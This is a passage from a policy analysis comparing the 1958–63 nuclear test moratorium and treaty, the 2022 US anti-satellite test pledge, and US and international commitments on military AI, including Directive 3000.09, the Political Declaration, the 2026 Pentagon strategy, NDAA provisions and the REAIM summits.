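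Neither side could be certain that the other was complying. Data from American underground tests in 1958 suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about distinguishing small explosions from earthquakes. That uncertainty didn't matter, because the Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly. It announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded the first bomb on 1 September, a few weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists of the decision in July and brushed aside his objections.

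The new Soviet series included a 50-megaton bomb in October 1961. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats, lists it among the explosions that made people more worried about testing. By then the United States had also resumed testing, two weeks after the first test in the Soviet series.

Better detection could not have prevented this breach, since Moscow was willing to let everyone see it. The audience it had courted in 1958 also did little to punish it. Leaders of nonaligned states were gathering in Belgrade on the day of the first test, and their criticism was so mild that it angered Kennedy. The Soviet government wanted new weapons and a show of strength over Berlin, and it could have both if it accepted some bad publicity. The worked example illustrated this danger with a promise that fails after the temptation grows.

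### What produced the 1963 treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the territory of the testing state.

Fear is the most familiar explanation for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and gave the talks new momentum. The resumed tests had also alarmed the public. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the website Atomic Archive, credits concern about fallout with finally forcing governments to negotiate.

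But fear did not end their disagreement about inspection. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the failure to ban all tests in 1963 to this disagreement. American officials believed that seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of underground events, so they wanted to inspect a few suspicious sites each year. Soviet officials answered that each country's own detection equipment was enough. After the Cuban crisis, the two sides narrowed the dispute to whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, but they could not agree on a number.

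Once they dropped underground tests from the treaty, the negotiators in Moscow finished it in less than a month. The Nuclear Museum notes that they never agreed on a verification system. They could do without one for the tests the treaty still covered, because an explosion in the open air releases radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far from the site.

Detection explains which tests the treaty covered better than it explains when the treaty was agreed. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered similar bans in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev turned them down and accepted the idea only in July 1963. Atmospheric explosions were already easy to detect in 1959, so something else must have changed. The Cuban crisis is the obvious explanation, but both superpowers had also just completed huge test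 series and could now do most of their further work underground. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China may also have made a deal with Washington more attractive.

The contest for moral leadership seems to have been a modest cause compared with these. It helped bring about the Geneva talks, and it left both governments on record as favouring an end to tests, which made a flat refusal harder to defend. But the military side of the same rivalry led to the tests of 1961 and 1962, and without the alarm over those tests there might have been no treaty.

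The three governments did stop testing in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford suggest this could count as a major success for public health. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

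Some of those underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that Washington and Moscow tacitly agreed to keep their disputes over the leaks secret. Rivals have a reason to expose each other, but each side had leaks of its own and presumably valued the treaty more than the chance to embarrass the other.

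### The American pledge on anti-satellite missiles

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from Earth and hits a satellite. The fragments can stay in orbit for years and destroy other spacecraft. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own with such missiles. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from weapons tests by these four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

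Russia carried out the most recent of these tests on 15 November 2021. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. Sooi (2023) reports in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* that Audrey Schaffer, director for space policy at the US National Security Council, later said the test had spurred the administration to act and to take "a leadership role".

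Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the country also wanted to make this "a new international norm for responsible behavior in space".

Canada followed in May. By early December, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). Most of the European Union's other members joined in 2023, and the United States put the total at 38 in a 2024 statement to a UN committee.

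On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt an American resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, so none of the other countries that had destroyed a satellite supported it. Of the 38 states that have made the pledge, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile.

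Many more states voted for the resolution than made the pledge, partly because voting did not commit them to anything. A South African official told Sooi that developing countries often lack the technical and legal experts to judge what such a pledge would mean for their space programmes. The official also described a feeling that rich countries were telling poorer ones to stay away from milestones the rich had already reached. A Filipino official was considering a pledge but thought the countries with the missiles should be the ones to make it.

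### Russian and Chinese objections

Russia, China and five other states called the pledge a step in the right direction but insufficient. It left governments free to develop, build and deploy anti-satellite weapons, to use them in war, and to test them without hitting anything. It also did not restrict weapons stationed in orbit, which Russia and China want to ban through a treaty they have promoted in draft for years. France has pointed out that their draft would not cover missiles fired from the ground, the kind that Russia and China have tested.

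*Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values. The American pledge restrains the kind of tests that Russia and China have carried out. Their draft treaty would stop the interceptors that the United States plans to put in orbit under its Golden Dome missile defence project.

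China also disliked the way Washington presented the pledge. Its diplomats described the initiative as a search for advantage disguised as arms control, and a Chinese expert told Sooi that no state likes others to judge it morally. The expert added that it was "very hard for China to support a United States initiative and vice-versa". Several of Sooi's other interviewees also thought the issue had become extremely politicised.

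Racing for norm leadership can make a pledge harder for rivals to accept. The pledge probably attracted some countries because it was American. Canada's representative, for example, said that friendly relations with allies are always a factor when Canada sponsors a resolution. But being American also made the pledge harder to accept for Russia and China, whose restraint mattered most.

### Giving up what one no longer needs

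Critics of both halts argued that leaders renounce only what they no longer need. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 after completing a series of tests. The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, so by 2022 it had had 14 years to study the results. Russian diplomats said that a ban would leave some states with a sword while others had no shield, and Iran argued that it would favour the countries that already had the weapon.

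There is good evidence that the American pledge required little sacrifice. The Defense Department was among its earliest and strongest supporters. A senior official from an allied country told Sooi that Washington was keen to keep some freedom to operate in space, and that the drafters chose the words "destructive" and "direct-ascent" with this in mind.

The technology also helps, because a country that tests its missile defences is practising much of what it would need to shoot down a satellite, without leaving debris in orbit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that missile defence interceptors and anti-satellite missiles use largely the same rockets, sensors and guidance. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can usually lift it to about 1,000 kilometres,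 high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite can be an easier target than an incoming warhead because it follows a predictable path.

The critics are less persuasive when they say that the pledge gives the United States an unfair advantage. If destructive tests have little military value, other countries also lose little by giving them up. The complaint is strongest for a country that has never tested, because engineers learn more from a first success than from a second, and a first success shows the world that the weapon works. The Chinese expert thought that India's 2019 test served mainly to show that India belonged among the countries with such weapons. Russia and China already did, so the pledge would have required roughly the same of them as of the United States. The charge of unfairness was much stronger in 1958, when an immediate halt would have prevented an American test series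 that was ready to start.

A promise that is easy to keep today can become hard to keep later. The Lowy Institute's contributor imagines a Pentagon planner who doubts a weapon that can never be tested destructively, and who wants to be able to resume such tests after a surprise from Russia or China. According to the Chinese expert, a government under severe threat might destroy a satellite to show its determination. A state that had made the pledge would then have to choose between keeping it and sending that signal. The United States has not yet faced that choice, so its conduct since 2022 shows only that it keeps the pledge when doing so is easy.

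Supporters of the pledge answer that it is specific and that a breach is visible to others. Many proposals for arms control in space fail because nobody can define the forbidden object. For example, a satellite built to repair others could also disable them. A missile that destroys something in orbit is much easier to recognise, and American trackers could count the debris from the Russian test within a day. Russia and Iran complained that the resolution neither defined an anti-satellite test nor set up a means of verification, but the debris such a test leaves makes up for much of what is missing.

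Everyone can see when a government destroys a satellite, but they might still argue over whether it was a test. When the United States shot down its own failing satellite in 2008, it said it was protecting people on the ground and never called the operation a weapons test. A government that wanted to break the 2022 pledge could give a similar reason.

### The pledge in 2026

No administration has withdrawn the American pledge. There are no public reports that any country has destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in 2021.

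However, the pledge now has few active defenders in Washington. In October 2025 the United States told the UN that it favoured non-binding measures that would not constrain its "freedom to operate in outer space", and it did not mention the pledge. The following month the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*). In July 2026 an American delegate listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them, according to the Lowy Institute's contributor.

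Congress has never made the 2022 pledge law, so a future president could drop it without anyone's approval. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in January 2023, and nobody has since introduced a bill to make the pledge binding. In 1985, by contrast, Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union did not conduct such tests.

Five years without a destructive test do not prove that the pledge is working, because such tests are rare. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile between the American operation in February 2008 and the Indian test in March 2019, an 11-year gap with no pledge in place. There were four cases in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, and at that rate a five-year gap would occur by chance about one time in four. The record so far would look much the same if the pledge had had no effect, though it may have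 strengthened an existing reluctance to create debris.

The competition has since moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States operates weapons in orbit. In late October China tested one of its own, a satellite that fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fires satellite-based weapon at missile in unprecedented space test* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. An American commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said that China had tried to conceal the activity, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

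The Chinese test would not have broken the pledge even if China had made it, because the weapon was already in orbit and the target was not a satellite. Two people familiar with the test told Reuters that it left no dangerous debris field (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). The wreckage of a missile in mid-flight mostly falls back to Earth, so the norm should not get credit for this. Asked about the test, President Trump said that the United States was "leading the way" in space and was testing weapons there too.

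### Why some visible promises last

Both cases suggest that a promise lasts longer when others can see a breach, but the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows that visibility is not enough. The Soviet Union set off dozens of atmospheric explosions in 1961 and none after 1963, although such explosions were equally easy to see in both periods.

One important difference is how much each promise allowed. The moratorium covered all nuclear tests, so a government that wanted a new warhead had to break it. Under the treaty, the same government could test underground. The anti-satellite pledge allows even more, since the United States can rehearse with missile defence interceptors and put other weapons in orbit. A narrow promise is easier to keep but can achieve less. The treaty reduced fallout and the pledge may reduce debris, but neither stopped the rivals from improving their weapons.

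The consequences of a breach also changed. After 1963, a superpower that tested in the atmosphere could expect its rival to do the same and the treaty, which it valued, to collapse. The anti-satellite pledge has no similar protection, because Russia and China never joined it and owe the United States no restraint in return. The pledge is most likely to fail if one of them destroys another satellite and American commanders decide they must respond with a test of their own.

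Governments that make promises about military AI can copy the narrow wording of these commitments more easily than they can make violations as visible, because a drone that fires without a human order leaves no fallout or orbiting debris.

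## American principles for military AI and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon issued its first rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012, when few governments had any policy on them. It later wrote ethical principles for all its AI, and American diplomats turned these into a declaration for other states to endorse. In 2026 the department's leaders began to treat some of their own safeguards as obstacles. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of these promises, so their exact wording matters a great deal, and so does who inside the American government can enforce them.

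### Directive 3000.09

The 2012 rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A directive is an internal order that the armed forces have to obey, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on AI in American defence legislation, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own without anyone approving each shot.

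The directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate, with decent reason. A ship's gun with seconds to stop an incoming missile needs different supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, and a single rule would probably suit neither. But the vagueness means that someone could know exactly how a commander used a weapon and still not know whether the commander had violated the directive.

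The procedure is much clearer. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

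The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. Its announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), stated that the core was unchanged and called the department "a global leader in the responsible development and use" of such weapons. Complying with the directive takes time, paperwork and testing, but the department doesn't have to give up any type of weapon. Its compliance therefore reveals little about what American commanders would do if a rule barred a weapon they badly wanted.

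### Five principles for all military AI

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defence, adopted five principles for his department's use of AI. They apply to office software as well as weapons.

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
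- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A sensible buyer would want most of what these principles require anyway, since untested software can kill the soldiers who depend on it. Some of the requirements can still become a burden in war. For example, if a drone has to keep a radio link so that an operator can shut it down, an enemy can jam the link. A commander who kept the link anyway would be giving up something useful to follow the principle.

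### What the Political Declaration requires

The United States presented the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first international summit on responsible military AI. The current version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, fits on two pages and contains ten measures, most of which closely follow existing Pentagon policy.

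| Measure | What states should do | What it leaves open | Nearest Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles | How, and by when | None |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep AI use lawful | Which steps are appropriate | Law of war programme |
| C | Have senior officials oversee AI with serious consequences | Which systems count; oversight of their use | Directive 3000.09 |
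| D | Minimise unintended bias | How much bias is acceptable | Equitable |
| E | Ensure that relevant staff take appropriate care | Who is relevant and how careful they must be | Responsible |
| F | Make methods, data and documentation auditable | Any access for outsiders | Traceable |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and not to overtrust it | How much training is enough | Traceable |
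| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | How broad a use may be | Reliable |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | What a system must do to pass | Reliable |
| J | Be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching a system off | Which safeguards are appropriate | Governable |

Six of the Declaration's ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear, and no measure requires a person to approve an attack. The text calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", which an army could have while its weapons select targets on their own.

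The endorsing states also promise to implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, keep talking to each other, refine the measures and encourage other countries to join. The declaration sets no deadline or common format for reporting, so a state could release very little information, very rarely, and still say that it had complied.

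Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, defend much of this wording clause by clause. Only Steene, who advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration; Jenks is an Army legal adviser. They argue that testing should be "appropriate" because systems whose failure would be worse need more rigorous tests, and payroll software need not meet the standard of a missile. They also argue that states should minimise bias because nobody can eliminate it, and that the word "unintended" is needed because an army may want some biases, such as a preference in promotion software for officers with language skills.

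Their explanations are reasonable but confirm how little an outsider could check. They write that the auditing measure is not meant to let anyone outside a state's defence establishment examine its systems. Measure C covers the development and deployment of dangerous systems but not their use, which they say other measures address. Those measures, on lawfulness, care and training, all let each state set its own standard.

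The text also changed before most states endorsed it. Kahn compared the February 2023 version, which had 12 measures, with the revision that followed later that year. The revision added a measure on using AI to protect civilians and training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It removed the provision on decisions about nuclear weapons. The two additions expanded what states promised, so the revision did not simply weaken the text. But the nuclear provision was about as specific as such promises get, and Kahn thought the nuclear powers could easily have accepted it in a separate commitment, because the United States, Britain and France already followed it.

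### Who endorsed it

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, when Vice President Harris announced the total in Britain. By the end of that month there were 47. In January 2024, Kahn counted 49, and Javadi and Onderco (2024) counted 51 in *What does global military AI governance need?*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network. The total reached 58 by March 2025.

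China appears never to have endorsed the Political Declaration. Reports that it did probably stem from confusion with the summit's Call to Action, which 57 states, including China, endorsed in The Hague on the same day.

Fifteen states joined in less than four weeks, which suggests that governments found the Declaration easy to accept. Steene and Jenks stress that it creates no new legal obligations. American officials also worked hard to get states to join, and Javadi and Onderco credit a series of informal briefings in the autumn of 2023.

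Kahn sees the variety of endorsers as a strength. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and include Singapore, a leading developer of AI, and Malawi, which hopes AI will speed up its move to digital services. But a country with hardly any military AI gives up nothing by endorsing rules for its use, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how it would behave in a war. The rules may still help it later by giving its officials questions to ask about testing and training when a company offers to sell it a targeting system.

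### A shared safeguard or an American coalition

Kahn mainly argues that military AI needed rules that cover more than weapons. Diplomats had spent a decade discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, while most AI safety initiatives left out the armed forces. Both efforts missed much of what armies do with AI, including intelligence analysis and planning, and the Declaration covers all of it.

Kahn classes the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that makes countries less likely to misread each other. AI can work perfectly in tests and then fail in the field, and an adversary may mistake the failure for an attack. If every army tests its systems properly, there will be fewer such failures. Her precedents include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents between American and Soviet ships at sea.

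Kahn's precedents, the hotline and the naval agreement, were useful because both adversaries took part. The Declaration mostly brings together the United States and its partners, so it does least to prevent the most dangerous misunderstanding, one between American and Chinese or Russian forces. It could still keep an ally's accident from starting a crisis, but that is a smaller benefit than her examples imply. Kahn also thought the endorsers needed a way to measure progress, which the Declaration does not provide.

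Javadi and Onderco, both at Erasmus University Rotterdam, conclude that the Declaration's main purpose was to influence China's behaviour and gather states around an American view of military AI. The United States unveiled the Declaration on the summit's last day and, they write, surprised the organisers. The summit's Call to Action didn't mention it, apparently so that China would still sign. Javadi and Onderco also cite the American goal of defining "irresponsible state behavior", Washington's limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and a national security strategy that describes China as intent on reshaping the international order. They prefer the summits, where companies, researchers and campaigners have a voice as well as governments.

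Much of their evidence is about American policy towards China in general. The Declaration doesn't mention China or any other rival, and none of its ten measures would hurt China if China adopted them. Their account of how the United States launched it is more persuasive. The United States surprised the hosts of a meeting that China was attending, which it probably wouldn't have done if its first aim had been to bring China in. As with the pledge on anti-satellite missiles, American sponsorship seems to have helped bring in allies but made it harder for rivals to join.

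### What happened after the signatures

Steene and Jenks called the Declaration "only a first step" and expected endorsing states to start meeting early in 2024. Delegates from about 60 countries met near Washington that March. Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States agreed to lead a year of work in three groups, one each on testing, accountability and oversight.

This was more than many political declarations achieve. But the 2024 groups met to share good practice. Unlike the meetings that reviewed the Helsinki Final Act, they did not require governments to answer questions about their own conduct. It is unclear whether the groups continued after January 2025, when an administration much less interested in such diplomacy took office in Washington.

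### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, sent its senior leaders a new AI strategy. The six-page memo orders the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth set up seven projects to lead this change. One is to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third would give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models.

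Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". So he told the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend.

That last step depends on the size of two risks, and Hegseth estimated neither. He also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries. A country that is ahead can usually spend more time on testing than one that is behind, though a lead in AI may not last long. Sullivan, responding to the same race, had argued in 2024 that safety would help the armed forces adopt AI faster, whereas Hegseth concluded that they should tolerate more risk.

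Several of Hegseth's orders concern testing. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove whatever slows it down. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are requirements of this kind. The directive has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not say whether that procedure or the board would prevail if they conflicted.

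The memo's section on "responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" that stops them from giving truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", a requirement that became central to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Responsible AI, which in 2020 meant care and testing by the department itself, in Hegseth's version mostly means limits on what suppliers may build into their products or write into their contracts. This is close to hollowing out, since the department kept the term but changed its meaning.

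Hegseth did not repeal the earlier commitments. His memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, the five principles or the Political Declaration, though it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that this could confuse commanders, who might interpret the old standard differently or ignore it. The article calls that standard "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has opposed in international talks. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which is easier to satisfy.

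The emphasis on speed was not entirely new either. Defense One noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for rapid adoption of commercial AI. The two administrations differ most clearly in how they weighed speed against caution when these conflicted.

It is very hard to say whether the United States has broken the Declaration. A general-purpose chatbot for three million people fits badly with the measure on "explicit, well-defined uses", and 30 days is a short time for "appropriate and rigorous testing". But the department could define the chatbot's use as office work and call a quick test appropriate for it. The memo doesn't prove that officials skipped any test. The Declaration is so loosely worded that the department could do much less testing than before without clearly violating it.

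### Rewriting the directive

In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Parts of the order resemble the older principles. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the order requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it makes commanders at every level personally accountable for some of its rules. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

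Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration put in charge of the previous update, was fairly relaxed about another update. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the 2023 directive was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. That priority is the strongest reason for optimism about the directive, because soldiers don't want weapons that fail. But it doesn't address the risk of a weapon that works reliably and leaves people very little time to judge what it is doing.

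Changes to definitions may matter as much as changes to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The special reviews apply only to weapons that count as autonomous, so if officials narrowed that category, fewer weapons would need senior approval even if the phrase stayed the same. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

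### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

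The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, keep them supplied and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, though such statements rarely repeat every rule that applies, so the omission isn't evidence that the command will ignore the directive. But the command will have a strong interest in approving large numbers of autonomous weapons quickly, which will probably make it harder for officials to insist on two rounds of senior review for each one.

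A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The project's leaders wrote that without legislation, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has.

### The attempt to put human judgment into law

Congress has been building its own checks on the directive for several years through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It added them in three stages, which Basumallik and colleagues describe:

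- Since the bill for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
- Since the bill for fiscal 2025, it has had to report every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- Since the bill for fiscal 2026, it has had to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason and the expected duration.

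These laws make it harder to weaken the directive in secret, at least from the committees that receive the reports, but none of them specifies what the directive must contain. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so an "urgent" exception could last for years.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further with a draft of the fiscal 2027 bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would also specify some of what that means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic it used to select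 targets.

The record-keeping requirement could matter most, because if a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, investigators could reconstruct why it selected that target and whether anyone had a chance to intervene. The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses, and its proposal would have made the directive's reviews a legal requirement. The Pentagon's operational test office would help check that weapons perform in realistic conditions, but the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

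The committee's draft largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also permitted a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its only outright ban was on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of the language came from a bill that senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, three days after Trump's order. The draft also included large parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the main draft, so it had support beyond the president's opponents.

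The House took a softer approach. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have required the Pentagon to update its policies, including the directive, with rules on testing, oversight and human involvement. Basumallik and colleagues add that it allowed a year for this and required procedures to identify which commander is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The comparison in Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* indicates that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's.

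### Did the earlier pledge help legislators?

Legislators clearly found the directive useful. The Senate committee took the central phrase of its text from the Pentagon's own policy and built on an existing review process. This probably made the text easier for Republicans to accept, and it would be awkward for the department to call a standard unworkable after following it for more than a decade. Gallego (2026) similarly drew on the directive in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, asking how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

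This resembles the way Soviet dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act, but American legislators have much more power. They can demand reports, withhold money and change the law. They might have written similar rules without the directive, since the dispute with Anthropic had already drawn their attention to autonomous weapons. The directive's contribution was wording that officials had already accepted.

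The Political Declaration seems to have contributed much less. It doesn't contain the phrase that the Senate committee wanted to make law, and its measures are looser than the directive's procedures. The domestic commitment was more useful, and the Pentagon adopted it in 2012, before governments were openly competing to lead on AI norms. That is some evidence against the idea that the race itself makes commitments binding. The Declaration could still become useful to legislators in other countries if their armed forces start cutting back on testing, since 57 governments besides the American one have publicly agreed that testing should be rigorous.

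The Senate draft borrowed the Pentagon's phrase, including the vague word "appropriate", though the draft's list of requirements would have left less room for interpretation. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft also did not address the directive's waivers, so it was unclear whether the deputy secretary could still suspend the reviews in an emergency.

The compromise between the two chambers appeared on 8 December in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Some of its provisions on procurement and research promote military autonomy, while others support oversight. They include standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a plan for army formations built around drones. Another provision concerns the leadership of the operational test office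 and the availability of its annual reports. These provisions do not show what happened to the Senate committee's rules on human judgment.

The Senate committee's wording would bind the Pentagon much more tightly than the House's approach. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. The Senate committee would put the duty to preserve human judgment in statute, so the board could not waive it and a later secretary would need Congress to remove it. Under the House's approach, the department would write the new rules, and the next secretary could rewrite them.

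## The REAIM summits on military AI

Smaller countries have also tried to lead on norms for military AI. In February 2023 the Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to The Hague for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 2,000 people came. South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

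The hosts wanted to be recognized as leaders as well as to establish rules. Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, promised in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) that his country would "remain a driving force" behind international agreements on military AI. Neither host competes with the United States or China for supremacy in AI, so rivals might find their leadership easier to accept. China endorsed the hosts' text in The Hague but not the American Political Declaration. This is only modest evidence that the sponsor mattered, because the hosts' text was also less demanding.

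The hosts were not neutral either, since both are American allies. Russia received no invitation because it had invaded Ukraine. Russian diplomats later called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

### What the three texts contain

REAIM's Call to Action (2023) mostly lists things that governments recognise or consider important. The Blueprint for Action (2024) turns these into principles, and the Pathways to Action (2026) recommends steps for putting the principles into practice.

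| Subject | Call to Action, The Hague 2023 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul 2024 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | States will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions | Nobody can transfer responsibility to machines; appropriate human involvement, including control over the use of force | States and individuals answer for omissions as well as actions; AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
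| Testing | A warning that adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm | A promise to discuss rigorous testing | Put testing requirements into policy and procurement; test each system for defined uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Follow-up | More dialogue; national strategies | More dialogue; help for developing countries | A national contact point; voluntary exchanges of policies and visits |

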